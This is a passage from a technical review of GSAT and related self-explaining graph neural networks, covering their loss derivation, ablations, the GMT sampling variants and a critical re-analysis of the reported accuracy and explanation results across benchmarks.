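$$I(G_S;G) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\left(P_\phi(G_S \mid G)\,\|\,Q(G_S)\right)\right] - \text{KL}\left(P(G_S)\,\|\,Q(G_S)\right)$$

Here $P_\phi(G_S \mid G)$ is the distribution over subgraphs of $G$ defined by the selector with weights $\phi$. Omitting the subtracted term gives an upper bound for any $Q$.

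Miao and colleagues choose a $Q$ in which each possible edge is present with probability $r$, independently of the others. Given the graph, the selector also draws its edges independently, so the divergence becomes a sum with one term per edge. For each graph the loss is then

$$-\log P_\theta(Y \mid G_S) + \beta \sum_{e} \left[\,p_e \log\frac{p_e}{r} + (1-p_e)\log\frac{1-p_e}{1-r}\,\right]$$

plus a constant for the pairs of nodes with no edge between them, which has no effect on training.

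They set $\beta$ to 1 divided by the number of edges, so the second part is the average penalty per edge. The recommended starting coefficient in the official code, Graph-COM's *Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT)*, is 1.0, which is easy to misread as the value of $\beta$. That coefficient applies to the average, so it corresponds to $\beta = 1/30$ for a graph of 30 edges.

### Why the loss does not reward deleting edges

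The table gives the penalty for one edge at $r = 0.7$, using natural logarithms, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The last column gives the chance that all six edges of a motif are kept if each is kept with probability $p$ and the draws are strictly yes or no.

| $p$ | Penalty per edge (nats) | Chance that all six edges survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.204 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.12 |
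| 0.9 | 0.116 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.309 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.357 | 1 |

Setting an edge's probability of being kept, $p$, to 0 adds more than three times the penalty of setting it to 1. In a graph of 30 edges, six of which form the motif, keeping the motif at $p = 1$ and leaving the other 24 edges at 0.7 gives a total penalty of $6 \times 0.357 = 2.1$ nats. Deleting those 24 edges instead raises the total to $2.1 + 24 \times 1.204 = 31.0$ nats. A well-trained GSAT model therefore keeps motif edges near 1 and leaves the others near 0.7 rather than deleting them, so the user has to choose a cutoff to extract the subgraph.

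The survival column shows why the probability of keeping each motif edge has to be so close to 1. At $p = 0.9$, each edge is kept in most draws, but almost half of the draws drop at least one motif edge.

Whether training marks the motif depends on $\beta$. Suppose the predictor is certain of the label when all six motif edges survive and otherwise guesses between two classes, for a cross-entropy of 0.69 nats. If every edge is kept with probability 0.7, the average cross-entropy is 0.61 nats. Raising the probability to 1 for the six motif edges removes this cross-entropy but adds 2.1 nats of penalty. Setting $\beta = 1/30$ averages the penalty over 30 edges and reduces it to 0.07 nats, so marking the motif clearly lowers the loss. At $\beta = 1$, the loss would be lower if the motif edges stayed close to 0.7, and the explanation would then show almost nothing.

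A weak penalty can also let the selector mark spurious edges. Raising one extra edge's keep probability from 0.7 to 1 adds only 0.012 nats to the averaged penalty in this graph. If an edge in the base reduces the training error by more than that, training will mark it, even if the correlation is spurious.

The example also shows that the penalty is a poor measure of $I(G_S;G)$, the information it replaces in the loss. Deleting all 24 background edges would reveal less about the original graph than leaving 70% of them in place, so the true $I(G_S;G)$ would be lower, yet the penalty is nearly 15 times higher. The upper bound is close only when $Q$ resembles the distribution of subgraphs that the selector produces. Theorem 4.1, the guarantee about spurious correlations, concerns the exact bottleneck and does not automatically apply to the loss that GSAT minimises.

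The choice of $r$ changes the relative penalties for keeping and deleting an edge. At $r = 0.5$, both are 0.69 nats. At $r = 0.1$, the penalty is 2.30 nats for keeping an edge and only 0.11 for deleting one, so it works much like a limit on the subgraph's size. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, $r$ starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.1 every ten epochs until it reaches 0.5 for BA-2Motifs and Mutag and 0.7 for the other datasets.

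### What the predictor receives

In the paper, GSAT removes the dropped edges and passes the remaining graph to the predictor. The code instead keeps every edge, multiplies the messages by $\alpha$, and treats a message multiplied by zero as a missing edge. Graph-COM explains that removing edges is hard to reconcile with gradient descent.

In the version of GSAT in GOOD, a software library for testing GNNs under distribution shift, the predictor receives the soft random weights during training. At test time, each edge has the weight $p$, with no random draw. A background edge with $p = 0.7$ still passes on 70% of its message, so the prediction depends on the whole graph with some edges down-weighted, not just on the few edges that the user sees. The test weights also differ slightly from the average training weights. At $\tau = 1$, an edge with $p = 0.7$ has an average weight of 0.64 in training.

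Dropping edges does not remove node features. Even if every edge had a weight of zero, pooling would still combine the features of all nodes, including those outside the explanation. The pooled features are enough for a task such as finding the more frequent colour, where the edges are irrelevant.

The code stores each undirected edge as two directed ones, draws a weight for each and, in GOOD, averages the two. With strict yes-or-no draws at $p = 0.7$, both directions would be dropped 9% of the time, while a single draw per edge would drop it 30% of the time. The noise is therefore milder than the description of the method suggests. Graph-COM fixed a bug in this averaging in November 2022, so older copies of the code are worth checking.

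Graph-COM replaces $p$ in the penalty formula with the random weight $\alpha$ and reports that this makes the model less sensitive to its settings, although $p$ can perform equally well. With this change, an edge with $p = 0.7$ incurs some penalty because its draws scatter around 0.7. In the paper and the code, $p$ is the probability of keeping an edge, although the project's FAQ calls it the probability of dropping one.

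Pictures of GSAT's explanations can make them look sharper than they are, because Miao and colleagues rescale the probabilities in each graph so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Probabilities from 0.68 to 0.72 would show as much contrast as probabilities from 0.7 to 1, so it is safer to look at the raw values as well.

### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of GSAT matter, Miao and colleagues removed the randomness, the penalty or both and retrained the model on Spurious-Motif. Without randomness, each edge has the weight $p$ during training too. The table gives their averages over ten runs with a GIN backbone, and each cell lists the results for $b$ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

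| Version | Explanation AUC | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GSAT | 79.8 / 74.1 / 72.0 | 51.9 / 49.1 / 44.2 |
| No penalty ($\beta = 0$) | 66.0 / 65.9 / 66.3 | 46.0 / 49.7 / 49.8 |
| No randomness | 59.6 / 55.8 / 55.3 | 40.3 / 41.9 / 38.0 |
| Neither | 63.4 / 60.6 / 66.2 | 43.4 / 45.9 / 42.3 |

Randomness matters most. Removing it while keeping the penalty lowers the explanation AUC by 17 to 20 points, which is worse than removing both. This is probably because a fixed weight of 0.7 never breaks the motif, so the penalty pulls all the edges towards the same value and the prediction error does little to pull the motif edges away from it.

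The penalty clearly improves the explanations, but its effect on accuracy is less certain. Miao and colleagues write that performance falls without it, but at $b = 0.9$ the version with no penalty is 5.6 points more accurate than full GSAT. The runs vary a lot, but this difference is a little over twice its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance. With PNA, the penalty improved both explanations and accuracy at all three levels of $b$. Removing the randomness from the PNA version lowered its accuracy by 17 to 23 points.

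They also tried replacing GSAT's penalty with an $\ell_1$ penalty. The $\ell_1$ penalty is proportional to the sum of the edge probabilities, so it always falls when an edge's probability falls. They tested strengths from 0.00001 to 1, and GSAT's penalty consistently did better. GSAT's penalty worked best with $r$ between 0.5 and 0.9. When $r$ was close to 0, the results were often worse or more variable, as one would expect if a low $r$ acts like a size limit.

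Tai and colleagues saw a similar problem in SMGNN, another model, which penalises the share of the graph that it selects. Its accuracy on BA-2Motifs was about 95–97% under a weak penalty, 93% at a strength of 0.5 and 81% at a strength of 1. A size penalty can therefore reduce accuracy even when a small subgraph is sufficient for the prediction, as the motif is in this dataset.

Graph-COM advises trying $r$ = 0.5 and 0.7 with penalty coefficients of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and choosing the combination with the highest classification accuracy on validation graphs, which are held back from training. But in the GIN results at $b = 0.9$, choosing by accuracy would favour no penalty and would lower the explanation AUC by nearly six points. If some graphs have known explanations, it makes sense to check both accuracy and explanation AUC.

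Miao and colleagues use validation performance to choose the epoch they report, and the validation graphs in Spurious-Motif do not contain the spurious correlation. Someone with real data will rarely have a validation set free of the correlations in the training set, so these results may not apply as well elsewhere.

The training and test graphs also differ in size, averaging 25 and 89 nodes. When Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary GNN on a balanced version, where the base is not correlated with the label, it reached only 43% accuracy on the test graphs. With the correlation, the same GNN scored between 34% and 40%. Much of the low accuracy on this benchmark must therefore come from something other than reliance on the base, and the change in size is the obvious candidate.

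### Starting from a trained model

GSAT can also start from a GNN already trained for prediction. This variant, GSAT*, copies the trained weights into the shared GNN and continues training with GSAT's loss. Because this training changes the weights, the explanations apply to the resulting model, not to the original one that a post-hoc explainer would explain.

Miao and colleagues report that this often gives better explanations than training from scratch and almost never reduces the original model's accuracy. On Spurious-Motif, the explanations improved, but the effect on accuracy depended on the backbone. Each cell again lists results for $b$ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

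| Model | Explanation AUC | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GIN, from scratch | 78.5 / 74.1 / 72.0 | 52.7 / 49.1 / 44.2 |
| GIN, fine-tuned | 85.6 / 85.6 / 83.6 | 46.6 / 41.3 / 39.7 |
| PNA, from scratch | 83.3 / 86.9 / 88.7 | 68.7 / 64.4 / 57.0 |
| PNA, fine-tuned | 90.6 / 89.8 / 89.5 | 69.7 / 67.3 / 61.5 |

(The first row differs slightly from the ablation at $b = 0.5$ because the paper gives two sets of figures for the same model.)

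With GIN, fine-tuning raised the explanation AUC by 7 to 12 points and lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. At $b = 0.9$, the fine-tuned model ranked a motif edge above a non-motif edge 84% of the time but classified only 40% of the graphs correctly, little better than guessing. Finding the right edges is evidently not enough for a good prediction, possibly because the background edges still reach the predictor with substantial weight.

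With both backbones, the explanations on BA-2Motifs and Mutag were slightly worse after fine-tuning. The variant is worth trying when a trained model already exists, but it needs a comparison with training from scratch.

Cai and colleagues add a step after training. They weight each edge by its score, run the selector again on the weighted graph and multiply the old scores by the new ones. An edge that scores 0.7 both times falls to 0.49, while one that scores near 1 both times stays near 1. With GIN on Spurious-Motif, repeating this step raised the explanation AUC by 2 to 9 points without retraining and left accuracy almost unchanged. Further training designed for the repeated passes brought the explanation AUC to between 80 and 84.

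Cai and colleagues' experiments also suggest that GSAT's accuracy is hard to reproduce. Miao and colleagues tested GSAT with the backbone that DIR uses for Spurious-Motif and reported accuracies of 53%, 57% and 53% at the three levels of $b$. Cai and colleagues trained GSAT with the same type of backbone and obtained 43%, 46% and 41%. They used four runs instead of ten, but the gap of about 11 points is so consistent across levels that differences in the training set-up are a more likely cause.

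## Predicting from sampled subgraphs instead of an averaged one

A GSAT edge with $p = 0.7$ belongs to 70% of the subgraphs that the selector would draw. But at test time, the predictor receives a single graph in which that edge passes on 70% of every message. Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that sampling subgraphs and scaling messages can lead to different predictions. If a selector gives probabilities to many subgraphs, the model should predict from each and average the results, which gives $\mathbb{E}[g(G_S)]$, where $g$ is the predictor. Attention-based selectors average the subgraphs first and predict once, which gives $g(\mathbb{E}[G_S])$.

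Suppose a predictor gives a house a probability of 100% when all six of its edges are present and 50% otherwise. If each edge has $p = 0.9$, 53% of the sampled subgraphs contain the whole house, so the average predicted probability of a house is 77%. The averaged graph has six edges of weight 0.9, unlike any sampled subgraph, and the predictor might treat it as either a complete or an incomplete house.

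### The subgraph multilinear extension

Chen and colleagues call the correct average the subgraph multilinear extension. For a graph $G$ with edge probabilities $p_e$ it is

$$F(p;G) = \sum_{G_S \subseteq G} g(G_S) \prod_{e \in G_S} p_e \prod_{e \notin G_S} (1-p_e)$$

The two products give the probability of drawing the subgraph $G_S$ when the selector samples each edge independently. "Multilinear" means that $F$ is linear in each edge's probability when the others are held fixed.

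Each edge can be in or out, so a graph with $m$ edges has $2^m$ subgraphs. The predictor may give a different output for each one, so an exact calculation requires running it $2^m$ times. A BA-2Motifs graph has about 25 edges, which means some 34 million runs for a single prediction.

Predicting from the averaged subgraph is exact when every edge probability is 0 or 1, because only one subgraph is then possible. GSAT rarely meets this condition, since its penalty keeps most edge probabilities near 0.7.

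The criticism fits GSAT better at test time than in training. *i-WiViG* (2025), which describes an interpretable GNN for images, also presents GSAT's probabilities as the edge weights in the forward pass. But during training GSAT's edge weights are random and mostly fractions, so its training lies between sampling real subgraphs and using the averaged one. The version without randomness, which did poorly in the ablation by Miao and colleagues, trained only on the averaged graph.

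### A signal that crosses the same edge twice

The two calculations can differ even in a GNN with no nonlinear steps. For example, suppose two nodes, A and B, are joined by one edge of weight $w$, and the GNN has two layers that only add up the neighbours' values. If A starts with the value 1 and B with 0, the first layer passes A's value to B and the second passes it back, multiplying it by $w$ each time, so A ends up with $w^2$.

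With $p = 0.5$, the averaged graph has $w = 0.5$ and halves the signal at each of the two crossings, so A ends up with 0.25. If the model instead samples the edge once for both directions, half the draws include it and return the full value of 1, and the other half return 0, for an average of 0.5.

The gap would disappear if the model drew the two directions independently, because both crossings would then succeed in only 25% of draws. A path over two different edges has no gap either, because those edges are drawn independently. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) explains that the output of a linear GNN is a sum over paths through its layers. With two layers, the whole gap therefore comes from signals that go out and back along one edge. If the end nodes of an edge have values $x_u$ and $x_v$ and pooling sums the results, that edge contributes $p(1-p)(x_u + x_v)$ to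 the gap.

In Proposition 3.3, Chen and colleagues state the general result that a selecting model built on a linear GNN with more than one layer cannot reproduce the correct average. Their proof compares $p$ with $p^k$, where $k$ is the number of layers, which gives the example's 0.5 and 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and $k = 2$. However, the proof makes this comparison for every pair of nodes, as if each signal crossed the same edge $k$ times. This exaggerates the gap, and positive and negative node values could cancel it out. The conclusion holds for most graphs but not all.

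Real GNNs also have nonlinear steps, which can widen the gap. Chen and colleagues measured the gap in GSAT on BA-2Motifs and Mutag, with one to five layers of either GIN or a linear GNN. They report that it grew with the number of layers.

### GMT-lin and GMT-sam

Chen and colleagues propose two fixes under the name GMT (graph multilinear net). GMT-lin applies the edge weights in only one layer and leaves every edge at full strength in the others. In the example, this halves the signal only once, so A ends up with the correct 0.5.

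This repair creates an error on paths over two different edges. If each edge has $p = 0.5$, sampling gives an average of 0.25, but GMT-lin gives 0.5 because it weights only one of them. In the linear case, GMT-lin computes the exact average for a different model, in which one layer receives the sampled subgraph and the others receive the whole graph. Edges outside the explanation therefore pass on their full messages in all the layers that receive the whole graph. Chen and colleagues found that weighting the first layer worked better than weighting the last, but did not establish why.

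GMT-sam estimates the average by sampling. It draws $t$ subgraphs in which each edge is either fully present or absent, predicts from each one and averages the predicted probabilities. Training minimizes the sum of GSAT's penalty and the classification loss of this average. To get a gradient from binary draws, it uses a straight-through estimator, which computes the prediction with edge weights of 0 and 1 but computes the gradient as if the weights varied smoothly.

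The more subgraphs GMT-sam draws, the closer its average is likely to be to the exact one. Theorem 5.1 in the paper shows that the chance of an error above any given size falls exponentially with the number of draws. At a fixed level of confidence, halving the error takes four times as many draws. With two classes and 100 draws, the theorem implies that the predicted probability is within about 0.35 of the exact value with 95% confidence. Ordinary sampling theory gives about 0.10, so the real error should be much smaller than the theorem's bound. Neither figure measures whether the selector has given high probabilities to the right edges.

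Each draw needs its own run of the predictor, which makes training slower. Chen and colleagues measured these times, in seconds per epoch.

| Data set and backbone | GSAT | GMT-lin | GMT-sam | Draws in GMT-sam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs, GIN | 0.70 | 0.68 | 6.25 | 100 |
| BA-2Motifs, PNA | 1.00 | 1.02 | 17.03 | 100 |
| MNIST-75sp, GIN | 41.3 | 41.1 | 136.6 | 100 |
| MNIST-75sp, PNA | 81.0 | 81.1 | 280.8 | 20 |

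On MNIST-75sp, a full training run took around six hours, about as long as DIR.

More draws can also make training worse. GSAT's penalty is zero when every edge has $p = r$, and Chen and colleagues found that a selector settles into this useless solution more easily when it samples many subgraphs. One likely reason is that incomplete draws raise the loss less when the model averages the predictions before computing it. In the house example with $p = 0.9$, the loss is 0.32 nats if the model computes it for each draw separately and 0.27 if it averages the predictions first, so raising $p$ to 1 reduces the loss by less. Chen and colleagues' remedies are to begin with a single draw, to start $r$ as high as 1.0 and to use a heavier penalty early in training. Among the graph data sets in the earlier tables, they needed these only for BA-2Motifs and MNIST-75sp with GIN.

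Both repairs, GMT-lin and GMT-sam, gave better explanations than GSAT on Spurious-Motif. With GIN, the explanation AUC at $b$ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 was 74.5, 73.0 and 65.3 for GSAT; 76.1, 76.5 and 80.6 for GMT-lin; and 85.5, 84.7 and 73.5 for GMT-sam. GMT-lin did best at $b$ = 0.9, where the spurious correlation was strongest, and took no extra time.

But Chen and colleagues did not compare GMT with the fine-tuned version of GSAT, which starts from a trained GNN. That version's explanation AUC in Miao and colleagues' experiments was at least as high as GMT-sam's at all three levels, so starting from a trained GNN may improve the explanations as much as sampling subgraphs does.

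### Training a new predictor on a frozen selector

GMT-sam would normally have to sample many subgraphs for every test graph as well. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues freeze the trained selector and train a new predictor on its output, using only the classification loss. Unlike the original predictor, the new one does not share weights with the selector. It needs only one pass per graph, so prediction takes about as long as with GSAT.

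This new predictor takes the graph with fractional edges, the same input that Chen and colleagues criticise in earlier models. Using it is arguably reasonable at this stage, because the selector's probabilities no longer change and the predictor can learn how these particular fractions relate to the label. The final model still computes $g(\mathbb{E}[G_S])$, however, and sampling affects it only through the selector.

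To measure the new predictor's effect, Chen and colleagues compared accuracy on Spurious-Motif before and after retraining, and did the same for GSAT with GIN. Each cell gives the mean percentage accuracy over ten runs at $b$ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Model | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| GSAT, GIN | 47.5 / 43.6 / 45.4 | 46.5 / 45.1 / 47.8 |
| GMT-sam, GIN | 46.9 / 48.8 / 46.8 | 60.1 / 54.3 / 55.8 |
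| GMT-sam, PNA | 60.0 / 61.7 / 53.0 | 72.0 / 69.7 / 67.9 |

Sampling during training did not by itself improve predictions. With GIN at $b = 0.5$, GMT-sam was no more accurate than GSAT before retraining, but 13 points more accurate afterwards. Accuracy varied by about five points from run to run, so a difference that large over ten runs is very unlikely to be due to chance. With PNA, GMT-sam before retraining was less accurate than GSAT at the two lower levels of $b$, where GSAT scored 68.4% and 67.8%.

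Retraining did not help GSAT much either. The changes of −1 to +2 points are within the variation between runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that GMT-sam's selector has already removed the spurious signals, so a new predictor can learn the right relation from what remains. The higher explanation AUC is consistent with this.

Their comparison of nine retraining methods suggests another cause. The methods differ in how the new predictor starts, how it uses the weights and whether some weights change first. The table shows the accuracy of the most informative ones with GIN, again at the three levels of $b$.

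| What the new predictor receives | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The selector's weights, unchanged | 47.7 / 44.1 / 40.7 |
| The highest weights raised to 1 | 44.5 / 49.8 / 50.2 |
| The lowest weights set to 0 | 60.1 / 54.3 / 55.8 |
| The lowest weights set to 0, with the predictor starting from its old parameters | 58.8 / 55.0 / 55.8 |

Retraining alone did not improve accuracy at $b = 0.5$ and lowered it at the other two levels. Accuracy rose to 60.1% only when Chen and colleagues also deleted a share of the lowest-scored edges. Whether retraining started from a fresh predictor or the old one made almost no difference. Deletion probably helps because it stops low-scored edges in the base from passing on messages.

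It is unclear from the ablation whether the retrained GSAT also had its lowest-scored edges deleted. If it did not, the comparison cannot separate the effect of a better selector from that of deleting edges. Deletion could help regardless of the quality of the scores, because test graphs in Spurious-Motif are much larger than training graphs. Their background edges contribute more messages, and deleting many edges brings the total closer to its level in training. Applying the same deletion to GSAT and its fine-tuned version, and deleting the same number of edges at random, would settle much of this.

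There are two more reasons to read the 13-point gain cautiously. First, Miao and colleagues reported 52.7% for GSAT at $b = 0.5$, which makes the gain about seven points. Second, Chen and colleagues ran GSAT with its recommended settings, but for GMT-sam they searched over $r$, the penalty, the number of draws and the nine retraining variants. They chose by accuracy on validation graphs free of the spurious correlation, and someone without such graphs might not have picked deletion.

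Deletion is easy to try on any trained selector. It also brings the predictor's input closer to the subgraph that the user sees, although the predictor still receives node features. But someone has to choose what share of edges to delete, which brings back the problem of fixed quotas when the relevant part of the graph varies in size.

### Counterfactual fidelity

Chen and colleagues also wanted to measure how much a prediction depends on the selected subgraph, so they define a property called counterfactual fidelity. A model has this property if, whenever the true label probabilities of two graphs differ by at least some amount $\delta$, its predictions for them differ by at least a fixed fraction of $\delta$.

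Checking every pair of graphs is impossible, so the practical test replaces the edge weights with random ones. Before the sigmoid, the random weights match the average and spread of the selector's scores. The test measures the total variation distance between the original and new predictions and averages it over many random replacements. With two classes, this distance is the size of the change in either class's predicted probability. If the prediction hardly changes, the ranking of the edges had little influence on it.

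On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, counterfactual fidelity was two to three times as high with simulated sampling (GMT-sam with 10 or 100 draws) as with GSAT. With other distance measures, the gap grew to up to ten times. Using 100 draws did not always score higher than using 10.

Part of this gap may come from the selector. If GSAT gives nearly all edges a probability around 0.7, random weights with the same spread will also be close to 0.7, so the prediction will barely change even if it depends heavily on the edges. A high score also does not mean that the model uses the right edges, since a model that relied entirely on the base could be just as sensitive. The size of the perturbation matters too. Azzolin and colleagues varied it in 2025 and found that a related score for GSAT ranged from 0.27 to 0.50.

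The theory does not prove that sampling leads to high counterfactual fidelity. Chen and colleagues prove that a model has high counterfactual fidelity if its predictions are close to the true label probabilities. Theorem 5.1 shows only that GMT-sam's estimate is close to the exact average for its own predictor, and that average may be far from the true probabilities.

The difference was also much smaller in the experiments on classifying single nodes, such as papers in a citation network. On four of five data sets, GMT-sam's counterfactual fidelity was 1% to 19% higher than GSAT's. On the fifth it was about twice as high, but it varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

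## Measuring the accuracy cost

Miao and colleagues concluded that GSAT explains its predictions without making them less accurate, and Chen and colleagues reported even higher accuracy for GMT. Most of their measurements support this. But the result depends on the backbone and on whether the test graphs resemble the training graphs, and some of the largest differences appear in one team's experiments but not in another's.

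### Conditions for a fair comparison

The opaque model and the selecting model need the same backbone in every detail, including the number of layers, the length of the node vectors and the training schedule. Chen and colleagues used two layers and 64 numbers per node for GIN, but four layers and 80 numbers per node for PNA. Comparing an opaque GIN with a selecting model built on PNA would therefore measure the effect of a larger network as well as that of selection.

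A fair comparison also requires tuning both models equally. For GMT-sam, Chen and colleagues searched over three values of $r$, four penalty strengths and up to six numbers of draws, which gives as many as 72 combinations, not counting the options for warm-up and retraining. GSAT had no such search. The GIN and PNA scores in their table match those of Miao and colleagues to the second decimal, so Chen and colleagues evidently copied the scores and did not tune the opaque models. Some of GMT-sam's lead over the opaque models could come from this difference in tuning.

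Training the same model twice gives different scores, because the initial weights are random. Papers usually report the mean of several runs and their standard deviation, which measures how much single runs vary. The difference between two means is less uncertain than a single run. With $n$ runs of each model and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}}$$

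and a difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

On OGBG-MolHIV, Miao and colleagues measured a ROC AUC of 76.7 for the opaque GIN and 76.5 for GSAT, with standard deviations of 1.25 and 1.53 over ten runs each. The standard error of the difference is 0.62, so the 0.2-point drop could easily be due to chance. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 1.1 points to a loss of 1.5, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest loss.

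Miao and colleagues instead mark an interpretable model as significantly better if its mean minus one standard deviation is above the backbone's mean, but they do not mark significantly worse models. The same rule in reverse would mark three results as significantly worse: DIR and IB-subgraph on MNIST-75sp, and GSAT with PNA on Spurious-Motif at $b = 0.9$.

Ordinary and shifted test data need separate scores, because ignoring part of the graph can raise accuracy on one and lower it on the other. Suppose a model relies only on the motif in Spurious-Motif and identifies it correctly 80% of the time, so that it scores 80% whether or not the base is correlated with the label. At $b = 0.9$, a model that relied only on the base would score 90% with the correlation and 33% without it. Selecting the motif instead of the base would lower accuracy by 10 points on ordinary test data and raise it by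 47 on shifted data. The published scores for Spurious-Motif are all for shifted graphs, so they don't measure the loss of accuracy on ordinary ones.

### Differences from the backbone

Two of the data sets below, ActsTrack and Tau3Mu, come from particle physics. *Interpretable Geometric Deep Learning via Learnable Randomness Injection* (2022) adapts GSAT to points in space, such as the hits that particles leave in a detector. Each hit becomes a node joined to its nearest neighbours, and the model, LRI, randomly drops points instead of edges. The label in ActsTrack is whether a collision produced a Z boson that decayed into two muons, and the label in Tau3Mu is whether a tau particle decayed into three muons. The backbone is EGNN, a GNN designed for positions in space.

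The table gives each selecting model's score minus the opaque model's, in points. A minus sign means the selecting model scored lower. The "original" column has results from the teams that designed GSAT and LRI, and the "rerun" column has results from Chen and colleagues. Where the original and rerun scores for the opaque model differ, the table lists both, original first, and compares each selecting model with the opaque score from the same team. A dash means there is no result.

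| Data set and backbone | Test data | Opaque score | GSAT or LRI, original | GSAT or LRI, rerun | GMT-sam | DIR | IB-subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-75sp, GIN | Ordinary | 95.7 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.8 | −7.2 | −2.6 |
| MNIST-75sp, PNA | Ordinary | 87.2 | +6.8 | +6.5 | +8.6 | – | – |
| ActsTrack, EGNN | Ordinary | 97.5 / 97.4 | +1.1 | −3.4 | +1.2 | – | – |
| Tau3Mu, EGNN | Ordinary | 86.5 / 82.8 | +0.1 | +3.6 | +3.7 | – | – |
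| OGBG-MolHIV, GIN | Shifted | 76.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| OGBG-MolHIV, PNA | Shifted | 78.9 | +1.3 | +0.9 | +1.7 | – | – |
| Graph-SST2, GIN | Shifted | 82.7 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.9 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Graph-SST2, PNA | Shifted | 79.9 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +2.5 | – | – |
| Spurious-Motif 0.5, GIN | Shifted | 39.9 | +12.9 | +7.6 | +20.2 | +5.6 | +14.5 |
| Spurious-Motif 0.7, GIN | Shifted | 39.0 | +10.1 | +4.5 | +15.3 | +2.1 | +9.5 |
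| Spurious-Motif 0.9, GIN | Shifted | 38.6 | +5.7 | +6.8 | +17.3 | −1.0 | +7.6 |
| Spurious-Motif 0.5, PNA | Shifted | 68.2 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +3.8 | – | – |
| Spurious-Motif 0.7, PNA | Shifted | 66.4 | −2.0 | +1.4 | +3.3 | – | – |
| Spurious-Motif 0.9, PNA | Shifted | 61.4 | −4.4 | −9.9 | +6.5 | −8.4 | – |

Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Miao and colleagues made 24 of the comparisons, and in 10 of them the difference is smaller than at least one of the two models' standard deviations.

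### Ordinary test data

Only three of these data sets have ordinary test data. On MNIST-75sp with GIN, GSAT reached 96.2% and the opaque model 95.7%. The difference is four standard errors, so GSAT probably has a small advantage there. With the same backbone, IB-subgraph reached only 93.1% and DIR 88.5%. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the selector, and DIR keeps a fixed share of edges, which is a poor fit for digits of different sizes.

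The gain of 6.8 points with PNA was measured against a weak baseline. The opaque PNA averaged 87.2% with a standard deviation of 5.6 points, so some of its runs probably trained badly. Adding GSAT raised the average to 94.0% and made the results much more consistent between runs, but the opaque GIN was still more accurate, at 95.7%. GMT-sam with PNA only matched the opaque GIN.

The physics results contradict each other. In the rerun by Chen and colleagues, LRI scored lower than the opaque model on ActsTrack (94.0 versus 97.4) and higher on Tau3Mu (86.4 versus 82.8). The original LRI experiments showed neither a clear loss nor a clear gain: LRI scored 98.5 on ActsTrack, and the opaque model scored 86.5 on Tau3Mu, about the same as LRI.

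Selection probably didn't cause the Tau3Mu difference, because GMT-lin also selects a subgraph but scored 82.6, no better than the opaque model in the same experiments. Some other aspect of the training must explain why some models score about 82.7 and others about 86.4. The difference between LRI and the opaque model is more than 60 standard errors because repeated runs gave almost identical scores, but repeating an experiment with new random seeds can't reveal a problem that all the runs share.

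*Interpretable Geometric Deep Learning via Learnable Randomness Injection* states that LRI never degrades prediction, which is nearly true of its results. On SynMol, a set of molecules with an artificial label, the version of LRI that removes input points scored 0.06 to 0.21 points below the opaque model with all three backbones, a difference too small to matter in practice.

### Shifted test data

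OGBG-MolHIV tests models on molecules whose core structures differ from those in the training set. With GIN, GSAT made no measurable difference on OGBG-MolHIV or Graph-SST2, but with PNA it raised the score on both by about one point. Miao and colleagues also tried PNA on five other molecular data sets from the same collection as OGBG-MolHIV. GSAT's effect ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 3.9, with an average gain of 1.6, although only two of the four gains were larger than two standard errors. These experiments show no sign that GSAT lowers accuracy on real molecules.

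GSAT's large gains are on Spurious-Motif, where it raises GIN's accuracy from 39.9% to 52.7% at $b = 0.5$. However, the opaque GIN is a very weak baseline, since guessing would give 33%. Switching from GIN to an opaque PNA raises accuracy to 68.2%, a gain more than twice as large as GSAT's. Adding GSAT to PNA raises it by only 0.6 points, within one standard error. Miao and colleagues describe PNA's good performance here as unexpected.

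Depth may explain part of the difference in accuracy. The four-layer PNA can use information from nodes up to four steps away, and so can GSAT, because it runs the two-layer GIN twice. The opaque GIN is limited to nodes within two steps. An opaque GIN with four layers would be a useful control.

With PNA, GSAT also made the model more sensitive to the spurious correlation. Between $b = 0.5$ and $b = 0.9$, the opaque PNA lost 6.8 points of accuracy and PNA with GSAT lost 11.7. At $b = 0.9$, GSAT scored 57.0% and the opaque model 61.4%, a gap of 4.4 points, or three standard errors. Chen and colleagues measured 51.5% for GSAT, which widens the gap to 9.9 points. Two teams found that GSAT does badly in this setting, although both gaps are calculated from the same score for the opaque model.

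Poor explanations do not account for this cost, since GSAT's explanation AUC with PNA was 88.7 at $b = 0.9$ in the original experiments. Similarly, DIR's explanation AUC with PNA at $b = 0.9$ was 85.1, almost the same as GMT-sam's 85.3, but its accuracy was 53.0%, compared with 67.9% for GMT-sam.

GMT-sam is the only model in the table that loses no accuracy beyond what rounding or chance could explain, and on Spurious-Motif it was more accurate than the opaque PNA at all three levels of $b$. That advantage depends on retraining the predictor, since GMT-sam with PNA was 5 to 8 points less accurate than the opaque PNA before retraining. A fair test would tune the opaque model's settings comparably and check whether randomly deleting edges improves its accuracy on these larger test graphs.

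Starting from a trained model is a simpler way to avoid losing accuracy. The fine-tuned version of GSAT with PNA scored higher than the opaque PNA on all six test sets, by 1.8 points on OGBG-MolHIV, 2.9 on Graph-SST2, 5.2 on MNIST-75sp, and between 0.1 and 1.6 on the three Spurious-Motif sets. However, the fine-tuned model had trained for longer, so attributing the gains to selection would require giving the opaque model the same number of extra epochs.

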